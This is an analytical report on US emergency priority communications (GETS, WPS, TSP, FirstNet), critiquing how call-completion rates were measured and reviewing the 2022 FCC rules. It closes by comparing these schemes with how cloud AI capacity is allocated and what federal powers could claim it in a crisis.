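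The GETS figures give some support to this. Emergency officials in Louisiana made just over 5,500 of the more than 40,000 GETS calls during Katrina and Rita, according to Fonash. Federal agencies, other states and companies made the rest. But many Louisiana officials may have had no working telephone, so low use doesn't prove they lacked cards.

People may fail to use a priority service because they haven't heard of it, haven't enrolled, or forget about it in the emergency. A survey that the NCS commissioned in 2006 found that cost was the biggest single obstacle for WPS. At the rates of the time, an agency with 100 phones would have paid $1,000 to activate WPS and $5,400 a year to keep it, before making any calls.

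At least a third of the 37 state and local agencies GAO interviewed also said that fees affected how much they took part. An Ohio official said that his agency considered WPS more useful than GETS, because its staff mostly used mobile phones, but couldn't afford it. Even among governors, 43 had GETS and only 8 had WPS. The government considered paying the fees but doubted that it could keep doing so, and the carriers said they needed the money to run the service.

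### Communicating without the telephone network

Where the telephone network had failed, people used other systems. SHARES is an NCS programme that links the shortwave radio stations of federal, state and industry organizations. During Katrina, 431 of its stations took part and passed an estimated 3,000 messages in the first 72 hours. On 1 September, a radio operator in Maryland telephoned SHARES to report that students were trapped on an upper floor at Xavier University in New Orleans. The programme's staff contacted a Coast Guard unit in Alabama, and helicopters rescued 100 people.

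The NCS also noticed that satellite networks had suffered the least disruption. In December 2007, it began a pilot to give satellite phones to as many as 65 emergency operations centres. GAO found that the NCS had no written criteria for choosing the sites and no method for judging the results, and that key staff who planned the pilot had left. The NCS ended the pilot in May 2009, after spending or committing about $900,000 of the $1.9 million budget.

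The Department of Homeland Security told the auditors that the pilot was complete and had met its goals, but further questioning revealed that the NCS had terminated it. The pilot showed that GETS works from a satellite phone. It also showed that the satellite networks gave no callers priority, so a GETS caller could reach the telephone network by satellite only if the satellite had spare capacity.

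### What counts as a completed call

The NCS divided the number of successful calls by the number of calls "originated". A call was successful if somebody answered, if the telephone rang unanswered, or if the line being called was already in use. This is a reasonable way to judge the network, which only has to make the other telephone ring. It doesn't show how many officials reached the person they wanted, because a call that rang in an evacuated office counted as a success.

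A bigger problem is that the denominator leaves out calls that never reach a carrier's equipment, because the data came from the carriers' monthly reports and call records. If a flood has cut off the line, the caller hears no dial tone and leaves no record. The same is presumably true of a mobile phone with no signal.

For WPS, GAO found that some failed calls went uncounted even when the phone had a signal. Carriers could identify a failed call only if it had reached the mobile switching centre, so nobody counted requests that reached the tower but got no further. WPS exists to deal with overload on the radio side, so the counts left out some of the failures that matter most.

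Nobody knows how many Wireless Priority Service (WPS) calls failed without being recorded. If there had been one unrecorded failure for every recorded attempt during Katrina, WPS would have completed 3,356 of 7,568 calls, or 44% instead of 89%. The National Communications System told the auditors that most of the recorded failures in Katrina and Rita came from damage, not congestion. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the unrecorded failures.

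### No figure for everyone else

A high completion rate matters only if ordinary callers did worse at the same time. The White House's *National Protection & Programs Division*, a 2005 budget assessment of the NCS, credits GETS with "far exceeding call completion rates by the general public" on 11 September, but gives no rate for the general public.

The NCS gave GAO two general estimates for ordinary calls. About 99% go through on a normal day, and about nine in ten fail in a highly congested network with up to ten times the usual volume. The second estimate fits the earlier example of 100 trunks, where about one call in eight would succeed at ten times the normal load. But the NCS did not measure the failure rate of ordinary calls in any of the emergencies where it measured GETS.

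Estimates of how much GETS helped during Katrina depend heavily on the missing completion rate for ordinary calls. If ordinary calls had a 10% chance of going through, GETS added about 24,000 successful calls to what its users would have managed with the same number of attempts. If ordinary calls had an 80% chance, it added about 4,000. By one count, more than 20 million calls failed on the day after landfall, but calculating a rate from that count would require the number attempted.

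Carriers could probably supply the figure. Cingular counted its ordinary call attempts in Washington and New Jersey on 11 September 2001, and carriers have to measure blocking to decide how many trunks to build. They may not want to publish it, since customers would see how badly each network did.

### The record, event by event

GAO obtained the NCS's figures for nine events. The percentages are completion rates, and "first day" means the first day the NCS counted.

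| Event | GETS attempts | GETS rate | GETS, first day | WPS attempts | WPS rate | WPS, first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 429 | 68% | Not listed | None | None | None |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19,071 | 95% | 89% | None | None | None |
| Northeastern blackout, 2003 | 1,087 | 92% | 92% | 116 | 82% | 59% |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 28,556 | 95% | 96% | 3,784 | 89% | 93% |
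| Hurricane Rita, 2005 | 14,139 | 95% | 91% | 2,308 | 88% | 91% |
| San Diego wildfires, 2007 | 5,152 | 100% | 100% | 2,617 | 99% | 100% |
| Hurricane Gustav, 2008 | 7,026 | 99% | 100% | 3,311 | 91% | 93% |
| Hurricane Ike, 2008 | 17,525 | 99% | 100% | 7,231 | 95% | 91% |
| Presidential inauguration, 2009 | 4,032 | 99% | 98% | 1,615 | 65% | 69% |

For Gustav, the daily GETS counts in the table add up to less than half of the total given for the same three days, so either the dates or the counts are wrong. GETS was still at an early stage in 1995, which probably explains most of the 68%.

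The totals for the largest events cover one to two weeks, so they overstate how well GETS performed early on. In the first three days after the 2001 attacks, GETS completed 89% of 3,586 calls, just under its 90% target. About four-fifths of the calls in the 95% figure came later, when the networks had largely recovered. The daily counts also cast doubt on the NCS's statement that GETS users made 10,000 calls in the "crucial hours" after the attacks.

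Rita shows something similar. The NCS began counting calls on 22 September, two days before landfall, while people were evacuating the coast. GETS completed 91% of its calls on those two days and 96% from landfall onward. Rita's damage can't explain the failures before landfall. Some may have been due to damage from Katrina a month earlier, but congestion during the evacuation seems at least as likely a cause.

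The measured WPS rate rose when Hurricane Ike reached Texas. It was 91% and 92% on the two days before landfall and 97% on 13 September, the day of landfall. Congestion may have eased once people had left. Callers near dead towers may also have dropped out of the count, which would raise the measured rate just as the service got worse.

The 2009 inauguration is the best test of WPS under congestion alone, because the network was undamaged. About two million people came to Washington. The government knew the date years ahead, carriers brought in mobile towers, and the NCS activated about 3,700 WPS accounts in the days before. On inauguration day, GETS completed 99% of 771 calls, while WPS completed 60% of 658. The WPS figure excludes requests that failed between the tower and the switching centre, so the true rate was probably lower.

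In San Diego, GETS completed all but five of its 5,152 calls, though ordinary callers complete about 99% of theirs on a normal day. Without knowing how congested the network was, we can't tell whether GETS helped.

### From "over 90%" to 98%

The official claims seem to show steady improvement, but they measure different things:

| Period | Reported rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Over 90%, or 95% | GETS |
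| Fiscal year 2004 | 98.4% | GETS |
| Fiscal year 2007 | 94% | GETS, WPS and a classified calling programme together |
| Fiscal year 2008 | 97% | GETS, WPS and a classified calling programme together |

The first two rows come from the White House assessment and the NCS's own accounts, and the other two from GAO.

The combined rate depends heavily on which emergencies happened that year. The San Diego, Gustav and Ike emergencies all happened in fiscal year 2008. Pooling their GETS and WPS calls gives 97.7%, close to the reported 97%, and Ike accounted for more than half of the calls. The same calculation for the 2009 inauguration gives 89.5%, just below the target. GETS calls outnumber WPS calls in every event in the table, so the combined rate can be high even when a third of mobile calls fail.

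These rates also don't show whether GETS meets its design standard of completing 90% of calls when call volume is eight times normal capacity. It could complete 97% of calls in a year with mild congestion whether or not it met that standard.

### Targets that the NCS had already passed

The completion rate was one of five performance measures that GAO examined. Two others counted subscribers, which the auditors thought measured activity but not whether the right people had access. The NCS had an unofficial goal of 2 million GETS subscribers, a number it took from a study of how many the network could support. It couldn't explain how that number related to how many people needed the service. It had a similar goal of about 225,000 WPS subscribers, which it couldn't explain either.

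Neither goal had a target date. The auditors calculated that, at the growth rates of the previous three years, the NCS might reach them between 2015 and 2047.

The annual targets were too easy. The NCS had 158,669 GETS subscribers in 2006 but kept its 2007 target at 155,000, and it had 208,600 in 2008 but kept its 2009 target at 204,000. WPS had 85,076 subscribers in 2008 and a 2009 target of 68,500, so the NCS could have lost almost a fifth of its mobile subscribers and still met the target. The target for cost per subscriber was also too easy, because the cost fell to $13.70 in 2008 and the 2009 target was $14.22.

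GAO preferred one measure that the NCS tracked, the share of federal continuity coordinators (the officials who keep each agency running in an emergency) who had priority access. This measure starts from a list of people who need the service, and GAO suggested doing the same for governors and mayors. Such a list would also have helped the Katrina panel, which could say that use was limited but not how far it fell short of the need.

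The audit was less critical of access control. The auditors checked 85 records of former officials and found that the NCS had generally followed its procedures, except in the cases of four former heads of federal agencies. The department objected that the NCS relies on each organization to report departures and can't be expected to act until it is told. The scheme does work that way, but the auditors had identified this reliance as a weakness. The NCS introduced quarterly reminders.

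### What became of the recommendations

The audit made three recommendations, and the department accepted all of them. The first was to write a plan for moving priority calling to internet-based networks. Congress was already dissatisfied with the planning. It gave the project $21 million in 2008 instead of the roughly $52 million requested, and withheld half of the 2009 money until the NCS produced a spending plan. The NCS finished a programme plan in March 2011 and later a risk plan, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The second was to produce a strategic plan that set out the resources needed, and GAO closed it after the department completed the plan in December 2011.

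The third recommendation was to improve the performance measures, including the completion rate. The NCS had agreed that the WPS figure was incomplete and said it was working with carriers to track every call. Four years later, the department had no documents to show that it had carried out any part of the recommendation. It pointed instead to its work on a cybersecurity framework. GAO found this work lacked detail and dates, and closed the recommendation as not implemented.

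This history suggests that plans are easier to get than accurate measurements. An agency can write a plan with only its own staff, but a more accurate completion rate requires carriers to record failures that their equipment doesn't capture, and that rate would probably be lower.

### Sandy, Maria and Helene

Three later hurricanes did severe damage to mobile networks: Sandy in October 2012, Maria in September 2017 and Helene in September 2024.

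GAO's event-by-event figures end in January 2009, so they don't cover any of these storms. The rates from Katrina and Ike are a poor substitute because the networks changed after those two storms. Any WPS rate for Sandy probably has the same gap as the earlier ones, because the department had not yet fixed the measure.

The completion rate is least informative when a storm leaves very few towers working. Suppose 1,000 WPS users were spread evenly across an island, only 5% of them were near a working tower, and each tried to make one call. If 45 of the 50 with a signal got through, the carriers would report a completion rate of 90%, although 955 of the 1,000 users had reached nobody. In practice, more users would get through, because towers' coverage often overlaps and people drive to where there is a signal. Their calls then compete for the same few towers, so priority matters again.

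## Priority for data: FirstNet and the 2022 FCC order

GETS and WPS depend on features that manufacturers built into telephone switches, which carriers are replacing with internet-protocol (IP) networks. These networks split calls, messages and video into packets and send them over shared links, so a priority caller has no trunk to queue for. CSRIC, the FCC's advisory council, warned in 2017 that the federal government could lose priority calling during the change. GETS and WPS also covered only calls, but emergency workers had come to rely on messages, web pages and video as well.

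### Carrying GETS and WPS over

The Department of Homeland Security began planning the move in the mid-2000s. It first improved the gateways where old networks meet new ones, so that a call's priority marker could survive the crossing. In 2010, it won approval for a larger programme to rebuild priority inside the IP networks themselves. CSRIC gives the schedule as it stood in 2017:

| Part of the programme | Work began | First service | Full deployment |
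|---|---|---|---|
| GETS in the long-distance carriers' IP networks | 2010 | 2013 | Planned for 2019 |
| WPS on fourth-generation (LTE) mobile networks | 2015 | Planned for 2018 | Planned for 2020 |
| Local landline networks, including fibre and cable | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Data and video | Planning from 2016 | Not stated | Not stated |

The department began with the three long-distance carriers, as the National Communications System had in the 1990s. Local networks again came later, even though GETS calls were already most likely to lose priority there.

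The new networks also made priority easier to fake. In the old system, the priority marker arrived with the call on a physical trunk, which identified the carrier that sent it. In an IP network, the marker is a line of plain text in the call setup message, and any equipment along the route can insert it. GETS could tolerate a few unauthorized users when each had to dial by hand, but software could forge the marker on thousands of calls at once.

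CSRIC proposed a fix based on the industry's defence against fake caller IDs. The carrier that checks the caller's PIN or phone would digitally sign the marker, and every later carrier would verify the signature before giving the call priority.

### A priority call is small, and a priority video is not

A telephone circuit comes with a fixed amount of capacity, so the old schemes only had to decide who got a circuit. On an IP network, a user can have a connection that is too slow or unreliable to use. According to CSRIC, a voice call needs about 64 kilobits per second in each direction and a delay of no more than about 150 milliseconds, and it can lose 1 to 2% of its packets without much harm. Video may need 5 to 25 megabits per second and tolerates very little loss. If a network only moves priority packets ahead of others, priority users get better service than everyone else, but it may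 still not be good enough for a call or video.

At 5 megabits per second, one video stream takes as much capacity as 78 calls. If a cell can deliver 40 megabits per second (a round number, since real cells vary a lot) and 200 members of the public are using it, five firefighters each receiving video at 5 megabits would leave 15 megabits for the public. That is 75 kilobits per person, enough for a phone call and little else, and eight firefighters would leave nothing. It was easy to keep emergency users to a small part of the load when they made three-minute phone calls, but a single fire crew with video can take most of a cell's capacity.

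Priority also ends at the edge of the mobile network. CSRIC cites an industry estimate that Wi-Fi and fixed connections carried 96% of internet traffic in 2014, and a forecast that they would carry 86% in 2019. It says that most of those networks could not prioritize one user's packets over another's. An official's video might have priority within the carrier's network and then compete with everybody else's traffic on the way to the server.

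### How a mobile network ranks its users

An LTE network makes four decisions about a priority user:

1. **Whether the phone may ask for a connection.** Under access class barring, phones in special classes numbered 11 to 15 can escape the limits on ordinary phones. American standards reserve class 14 for NSEP users.
2. **Whether the network accepts the request.** A phone with high priority access is exempt from several overload controls at the tower and deeper in the network.
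3. **Whether the connection gets capacity.** The carrier gives each connection a rank and two settings, one for whether it may displace others and one for whether others may displace it. A new connection can only displace one that ranks lower and is open to displacement.
4. **How soon its packets move.** Each connection belongs to a service class with its own rank and delay target.

CSRIC stresses that the rank in the third step does not affect the fourth. A firefighter might therefore have a connection that nobody can cut off but whose packets wait behind most other people's.

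The international standard for LTE gives these values for the fourth step, and the lowest number goes first:

| Type of traffic | Rank | Delay target |
|---|---|---|
| Push-to-talk voice for emergency services | 0.7 | 75 milliseconds |
| The network's own call signalling | 1 | 100 milliseconds |
| Ordinary phone calls | 2 | 100 milliseconds |
| Live video | 4 | 150 milliseconds |
| Buffered video | 5 | 300 milliseconds |

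Push-to-talk works like a two-way radio, which emergency services badly want. It has higher priority than the signalling that sets up everyone's calls. CSRIC thought this ranking suited a dedicated emergency network but was risky on a shared one, where heavy push-to-talk traffic could leave too little capacity for other services and even for the network's controls.

911 calls raise a similar problem, because LTE can give them priority too. After an explosion, there may be far more people calling 911 than officials with WPS. If both groups have equal priority, the officials lose most of their advantage, and many of the 911 calls will fail anyway because the call centre can't answer them all. A carrier can block 911 calls in a cell, but CSRIC says it must block either all of them or none, and carriers are reluctant to use this control for fear of blocking somebody who needs help.

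### FirstNet

FirstNet is a mobile network built around these tools. Congress created the First Responder Network Authority in a 2012 tax law, in response to the communications failures of 11 September 2001. The Authority is an independent body within the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. It received its own radio spectrum, known as Band 14. In March 2017 it signed a 25-year contract with AT&T to build and run the network.

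AT&T can sell spare Band 14 capacity to its ordinary customers, provided emergency workers can take it back. A few weeks before AT&T signed the contract, CSRIC listed open questions about the Authority's plans, including whether emergency workers could also preempt the public on a carrier's other spectrum. AT&T settled that question in December 2017, when it turned on preemption for first responders across its LTE network.

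Unlike WPS, FirstNet gives priority to data as well as calls, and its priority is always on, so a police officer doesn't dial a code. Only one carrier provides it, whereas WPS is available on every nationwide network. Local agencies also have some control over FirstNet priority, since the Authority's specifications asked for both national and local control of priority and preemption. CSRIC recognized that local control might matter because a person's role can change during an emergency, and someone trapped in a building or held hostage may suddenly need more priority than anyone had planned. But CSRIC also worried that local control could have bad effects on a network shared with the public and other priority users.

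Rival carriers now also sell priority and preemption to public safety agencies, so a fire department's treatment depends on the plan it has bought as well as the work it does.

### The fire department that ran out of data

In the summer of 2018, the Santa Clara County fire department in California sent a command vehicle to the Mendocino Complex fire, then the largest in the state's history. The vehicle used a Verizon data connection to track and direct crews. Anthony Bowden, the fire chief, said in a court declaration that August that the vehicle typically used 5 to 10 gigabytes a day. Its plan was called unlimited, but Verizon could slow the connection after 25 gigabytes in a month. At that rate, the vehicle would reach the limit in two and a half to five days.

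Verizon slowed the connection to at most 1/200 of its earlier speed. Staff at the fire used other agencies' connections and their own phones instead. When the department complained, a Verizon representative confirmed the limit and advised it to move to a plan that cost more than twice as much. Verizon later said its practice was to lift such limits in an emergency when a customer asked, and that its failure to do so was a customer support mistake.

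Verizon's billing rules, rather than congestion or damage, slowed an emergency user, and the company's exception for emergencies depended on a support employee knowing about it. Priority in the radio network would not necessarily have helped, because a cap on one customer's speed applies even when no one else is using the cell.

Bowden made his statement for a lawsuit over the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules. The repeal probably did not cause the slowdown, though many people blamed it. The old rules stopped carriers from slowing particular content or applications, but Verizon slowed everything on the connection, as the plan allowed.

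### The AT&T outage of February 2024

Early on 22 February 2024, AT&T made a change to its mobile network that contained a configuration error. The network reacted by disconnecting every device, including FirstNet users' devices. That July, FCC investigators reported that the outage lasted at least 12 hours, affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls, including over 25,000 to 911.

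AT&T reversed the change in about two hours. The outage lasted another ten hours because millions of phones tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the systems that admit them. Even if each of the 125 million devices had needed only one attempt, the network would have had to admit about 3,500 a second to finish in that time.

AT&T restored FirstNet first, by about 5 a.m., a little over two hours after the outage began. FirstNet users did much better than the public, some of whom waited until the afternoon. But they had no service for those two hours, and AT&T didn't notify FirstNet customers until almost an hour after restoring it. During the outage, agencies whose staff all used FirstNet lacked the backup that a few phones on another carrier would have provided.

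The FCC didn't report how WPS users on AT&T fared. WPS gives users priority over other callers on a working network, but AT&T's network was down for the first two hours.

### What the FCC changed in 2022

The FCC's rules for TSP dated from 1988 and those for WPS from 2000, so neither mentioned IP services. NTIA, on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security, asked for new rules in 2018 and 2019. The FCC adopted them on 19 May 2022, and they took effect on 4 August.

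| Subject | Earlier rules | Rules since August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What WPS can cover | Voice calls | Voice, data, text and video, at the carrier's choice |
| Preemption and degradation under WPS | WPS "does not preempt calls in progress" | Permitted but not required at all five levels, except against 911 communications |
| Starting a WPS call | The user requests priority each time | No set method |
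| TSP for circuit-switched voice | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| TSP for data, video and IP voice | Not mentioned | Voluntary |
| Performance reports from carriers | Not required | Not required |

Some of these changes only confirmed what carriers could already do. Because the FCC's rules did not mention data, the department had concluded that carriers could not offer it under WPS. Carriers and the FCC disagreed, but the FCC added explicit permission to end the confusion. As in 2001, doubt about the law may have held back priority service that the law already allowed.

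The FCC treated preemption in much the same way. NTIA had asked for permission to preempt or degrade other calls only for the top two priority levels. AT&T objected that this might imply a ban for the other three, so the FCC extended the permission to all five. Carriers don't need the consent of the person they cut off. The FCC also declared that the practice doesn't violate the law against unreasonable preference, for carriers subject to that law.

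The FCC's explanation shows that it meant to let NSEP users preempt other people, but the wording of the rule is muddled. Read literally, the rule lets a carrier cut off communications "from NSEP users", which would expose other priority users to preemption and spare the public.

FirstNet asked the FCC to leave it out of the new rules. T-Mobile wanted WPS users to get the same treatment on every network, including FirstNet, while AT&T and Verizon wanted to keep their public safety services separate. The FCC decided that the WPS rules don't govern priority inside FirstNet, which has its own statute, but do apply to any FirstNet user who also has WPS. The new rules put WPS level 1, which includes the president and governors, above every other priority service that a WPS carrier offers. AT&T offers both WPS and FirstNet, but the FCC didn't say how a governor with WPS ranks against a firefighter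 on FirstNet when they share a tower.

### Mandatory for the part that is disappearing

CISA asked the FCC to make TSP mandatory for data, video and IP voice as well. The FCC refused because some providers might not be able to offer it, and because its 2020 proposal had raised only a voluntary version, so nobody had submitted evidence about the cost of a mandate. Both reasons are fair, but the mandatory part of TSP shrinks every time a carrier replaces a circuit-switched line with an IP one, because the customer's legal right to priority repair becomes something the carrier may choose to offer. The president could reverse this in a war by using emergency powers in the Communications Act to extend the mandatory rules to services that aren't common carriers.

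The FCC did add one new duty. Carriers must take reasonable steps to keep information about TSP circuits secret, because a full list would show an enemy which lines the country depends on most. If somebody tries to force a carrier to disclose this information, the carrier has to tell the FCC and the department, before it complies if possible and otherwise within 48 hours.

The department also wanted a rule requiring carriers to report on WPS usage and performance. It already received such data under its contracts but hoped a rule would make the data consistent across companies. Carriers replied that a rule would duplicate existing reports and limit their freedom to change the service. The FCC noted that hardly anyone had answered these objections and declined to adopt the rule, as it did for TSP repair times. Instead, it asked the department for annual reports on TSP, covering the number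 of requests, the share of circuits at each priority level, and any abuse.

When the FCC adopted the order, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said that WPS had completed 100% of more than two dozen calls during that year's wildfires in New Mexico. That is too few calls to show much, and if the rate still leaves out requests that never reached the switching centre, it has the same flaw as the rates GAO criticized.

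### Rules or contracts

The FCC also considered abolishing its rules for TSP and WPS and leaving both to contracts, as with GETS. AT&T, Verizon and most of the trade associations that commented preferred this. Comments on a related proposal, which would have bound carriers to the department's own supplementary procedures, partly explain why. CTIA, the mobile industry's association, feared that the department could use such procedures to rewrite contracts after signing them. Verizon and T-Mobile wanted to be able to work out new technical problems directly with the department. Contracts also let carriers negotiate what they must do and get paid for it, which they can't do in the same way with a rule.

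T-Mobile nevertheless wanted to keep a limited set of rules. CISA opposed abolishing the rules, arguing that they protect carriers from claims of unreasonable preference and that carriers would be unlikely to offer priority without that protection. CISA also said that it had no contracts with TSP carriers and no basis for making any, because TSP customers deal with their carriers directly.

The FCC sided with CISA. It said that nobody had identified a fundamental problem with the existing rules, that both schemes had grown under them without major disruption, and that switching to contracts would burden the department. It also noted that abolishing the rules would make TSP voluntary for every carrier.

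The liability argument is weaker than it looks. GETS has run without an FCC rule since the 1990s and still has hundreds of thousands of users. The law against unreasonable preference applies only to common carriers, and the FCC accepted that IP services outside that category don't need protection from it. The argument is strongest for traditional voice service, which carriers are retiring.

The risk that carriers would drop out of TSP seems more serious. The government pays companies that sell GETS features, but a small carrier that repairs a hospital's line first gets a modest fee from the hospital and has to rearrange its crews during a storm. If TSP were voluntary, some carriers would probably decline, just as some local carriers never installed the GETS features.

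The FCC kept its rules for WPS but in practice shifted much of the program to contracts. The department and each carrier now negotiate how users request priority and whether the carrier preempts anyone. An ordinary customer can't learn from the FCC's rules whether an official's call can cut off his own.

### The programmes since 2022

By December 2022, CISA was developing a programme for priority voice, data, video and information services (Cooper, 2022, *CISA Develops New Program to Support National Security, Emergency Preparedness Communications*). The programme doesn't seem to have changed what most users get. In mid-2025, nine years after the department began planning for data, CISA still described WPS as a service for priority calling.

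Funding for the existing services is secure for longer. Edwards (2024) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency, on CISA's behalf, awarded ten-year contracts running until 31 March 2034 to Verizon, AT&T and Secure Federal Operations. Secure Federal Operations probably holds its contract for T-Mobile, since GETS's long-distance carriers are Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. The government awarded all three contracts without competition and at fixed prices. It has little choice of supplier, because only the company that owns a network can build priority into it.

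Enrolment has moved to mobile phones. WPS grew rapidly after 2016, while GETS had 341,058 users that year and about 3% fewer in 2022. CISA (2023) says that carriers waive their WPS charges, so an organization no longer saves money by choosing GETS.

FirstNet's position is less settled, because the 2012 law ends the Authority after 15 years, in February 2027. On 20 April 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill by voice vote to extend it, and in *National Broadband Emergency Network Extension Passes House* (2026), Bloomberg Government expected the Senate to agree. The bill would keep the Authority running until 30 September 2037, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *House passes First Responder Network Authority Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), but the Authority would lose its independent status. According to Route Fifty's *House committee approves FirstNet reauthorization*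 (2026), an official appointed by the head of NTIA would manage the Authority's staff, its board would gain two seats for public safety professionals, and NTIA would report to Congress every year on cybersecurity and on how many agencies had joined.

The extension was not yet law in late April, when *House Passes FirstNet Legislation by Voice Vote* (2026), from the fire chiefs' association IAFC, listed a Senate vote as the next step. If the Authority expires, emergency workers' phones should still work the next day, because AT&T's contract runs until 2042. But the government would lose the body it set up to enforce that contract, with 15 years left.

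## Who gets cloud AI capacity first today

Companies that sell AI computing mostly rank customers by what they have paid for, whereas mobile networks give police officers priority because of their jobs. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft rent out machines fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Model developers such as OpenAI sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. They usually charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word.

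Suppose hackers are attacking power companies through a flaw in widely used control software. One company's security team, which had been using an AI model to check a few pieces of code a day, now wants to run hundreds of copies at once, and so does every other company that uses the software.

### Limits, paid tiers and reservations

A customer first runs into the limits on its own account. Cloud providers set quotas on how many machines a customer can rent, and model developers set rate limits, usually in requests or tokens per minute. A quota doesn't reserve machines, so a customer well below it can still find none free. A rate limit can slow a customer even when the provider has spare capacity, much as Verizon's data cap slowed the Santa Clara County fire department in 2018.

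Within its limits, the team can pay for faster service. OpenAI sold this as priority processing until 30 July 2026, when it renamed the service Fast mode. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, answers come up to 2.5 times faster than with Standard processing, and the customer pays for what it uses. The customer's software selects Fast mode by adding one setting to each request. Microsoft sells a similar option on Azure, which customers can also choose request by request.

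OpenAI says that Fast mode is steadier than Standard processing "even during peak demand", so it is probably the nearest commercial equivalent of a priority call. But it shares its rate limits with the other tiers, so paying more per request doesn't raise a customer's limits. When the service was still called priority processing, OpenAI also warned that if a customer's priority traffic grew too quickly, the excess might go to Standard processing, though it described this as rare. This could well happen to the power company's team, because its traffic would jump from almost nothing to a great deal in the first hours of the attack.

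Large customers can avoid this problem by reserving capacity. Under Scale Tier, OpenAI sells a set number of tokens per minute in advance, for at least 30 days. The customer gets "prioritized compute" and a guarantee of 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of outage over 30 days.

The guarantee covers how often the service is available but doesn't cover how much extra work it will accept in a crisis. A team that bought too few tokens would have to compete for the rest. A team that bought enough for the worst three days of the year, and held that capacity all year, would pay for about 120 days for every day of emergency use, though it could use the capacity for other work on the other days.

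These tiers are open to any customer who can pay. The power company's requests therefore get the same priority as those of a shopping website on the same plan, and a small water utility on the Standard plan ranks below both.

### Machines that the provider can take back

AWS also sells spare machines at a discount, as Spot Instances, on condition that it can take them back. Spot customers agree to this preemption in advance because they have decided that their work can tolerate interruption.

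AWS normally gives the customer two minutes' warning before it stops or terminates the machine, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*. If the customer has chosen hibernation instead, the notice arrives as hibernation begins. AWS sends these notices only on a "best effort basis", so the warning isn't guaranteed. AWS can also signal earlier that a machine is at higher risk of interruption, but it can't always send that signal before the final notice, according to *EC2 instance rebalance recommendations*.

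Two minutes is enough to save a small job but may not be enough for a large one. A machine holding a terabyte of unsaved data would have to write more than 8 gigabytes a second to finish in time. AWS therefore advises customers to build software that can survive interruptions, for example by saving its progress at intervals. If 100 machines each save every half hour and lose power without warning at a random moment, the customer loses an average of 15 minutes of work on each, or 25 machine-hours in total.

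AWS can free a lot of capacity quickly by reclaiming Spot Instances, but the power company has no special claim on that capacity. The power company also can't safely run its own emergency work on Spot Instances, since it might lose them when demand is highest.

### A shortage inside the government

In May 2026, American intelligence agencies were short of computing power to run the latest AI models on their classified networks. Hoodline (2026), relaying a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the White House approved a classified request on 22 May for about $9 billion of Nvidia chips and the data centres to run them. Congress still had to approve the money, but officials were already moving about $800 million from other uses to begin buying. This is a second-hand account of a classified decision, so the figures are uncertain.

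If the account is right, a priority code on a commercial service would not have fixed the agencies' shortage. Classified work has to run on approved, separate systems, so a provider can't make room for it by moving ordinary customers off a public data centre. The agencies' solution was to buy hardware, which takes months.

The Pentagon's own use is growing quickly. A defense official quoted by DefenseScoop said the department used 894 million tokens a day for agentic workflows, in which AI systems carry out a series of steps with little supervision. He listed computing capacity among the "roadblocks" that the department was trying to remove.

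### What the government could invoke in a crisis

The federal government has several ways to get computing power from private companies, but none was designed as a priority scheme for AI.

| Power | Does it reach cloud AI? | How fast? | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cloud contracts | Yes, for the agencies that signed them | Quickly, within the contract's terms and the provider's spare capacity | Yes |
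| Priority-rated orders under the Defense Production Act | Probably, but untested | Hours to weeks | Yes, until 11 December |
| Voluntary agreements under the same act | Yes, if the companies agree | Months to set up | Yes, with no expiry date |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Probably the network links, but not the AI computing | As soon as the president issues an order | Yes, but the powers over wired networks need a war or the threat of one |

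Contracts would be the quickest of these because agencies and companies have already settled prices, security rules and billing. The Pentagon buys commercial cloud services through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. According to DefenseScoop, it has also made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put their AI products on its classified networks.

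A contract gives the Pentagon a cloud supplier, but not necessarily priority over the supplier's other customers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) notes that the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability depends on the same commercial power and servers that industry uses, so a disruption would affect both. Any terms that give military work priority don't seem to be public. The power company isn't a party to these contracts and would get nothing from them directly.

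### Priority-rated orders

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives the government more power. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and to put them ahead of other work. A supplier must fulfil these "rated" contracts and orders even if that means missing earlier orders from other customers, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE O 544.1B* (2026). A rated order for computing could therefore displace a company that had paid months ahead for reserved capacity.

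Title I covers services, so it seems to cover AI computing, and the act defines "national defense" broadly. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists restoring Puerto Rico's electrical systems after Hurricane Maria among the act's earlier uses. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used the act during California's energy crisis to keep gas and electricity sellers supplying the state's utilities. That case is the closest to the power company's, since the government was directing private suppliers to serve private or local customers.

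The president can use the power only after finding that the material in question is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet the need without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). These findings would be easier to make after a shortage begins than before.

Rated orders are also slow compared with a cyberattack. The Commerce Department's regulations generally give a supplier 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order and ten for one with the highest rating, though an order that responds to a disaster can set a deadline as short as six hours. After the provider accepts an order, its engineers still have to find the machines and move other customers off them. GETS can give a call priority within seconds because the carriers installed the features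 years earlier.

Another weakness is that the act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, but Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended the act to January 2026 and then to September. President Trump signed another extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a temporary spending law, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). This extension lasts only until 11 December, according to the bill's text in the Congressional Record.

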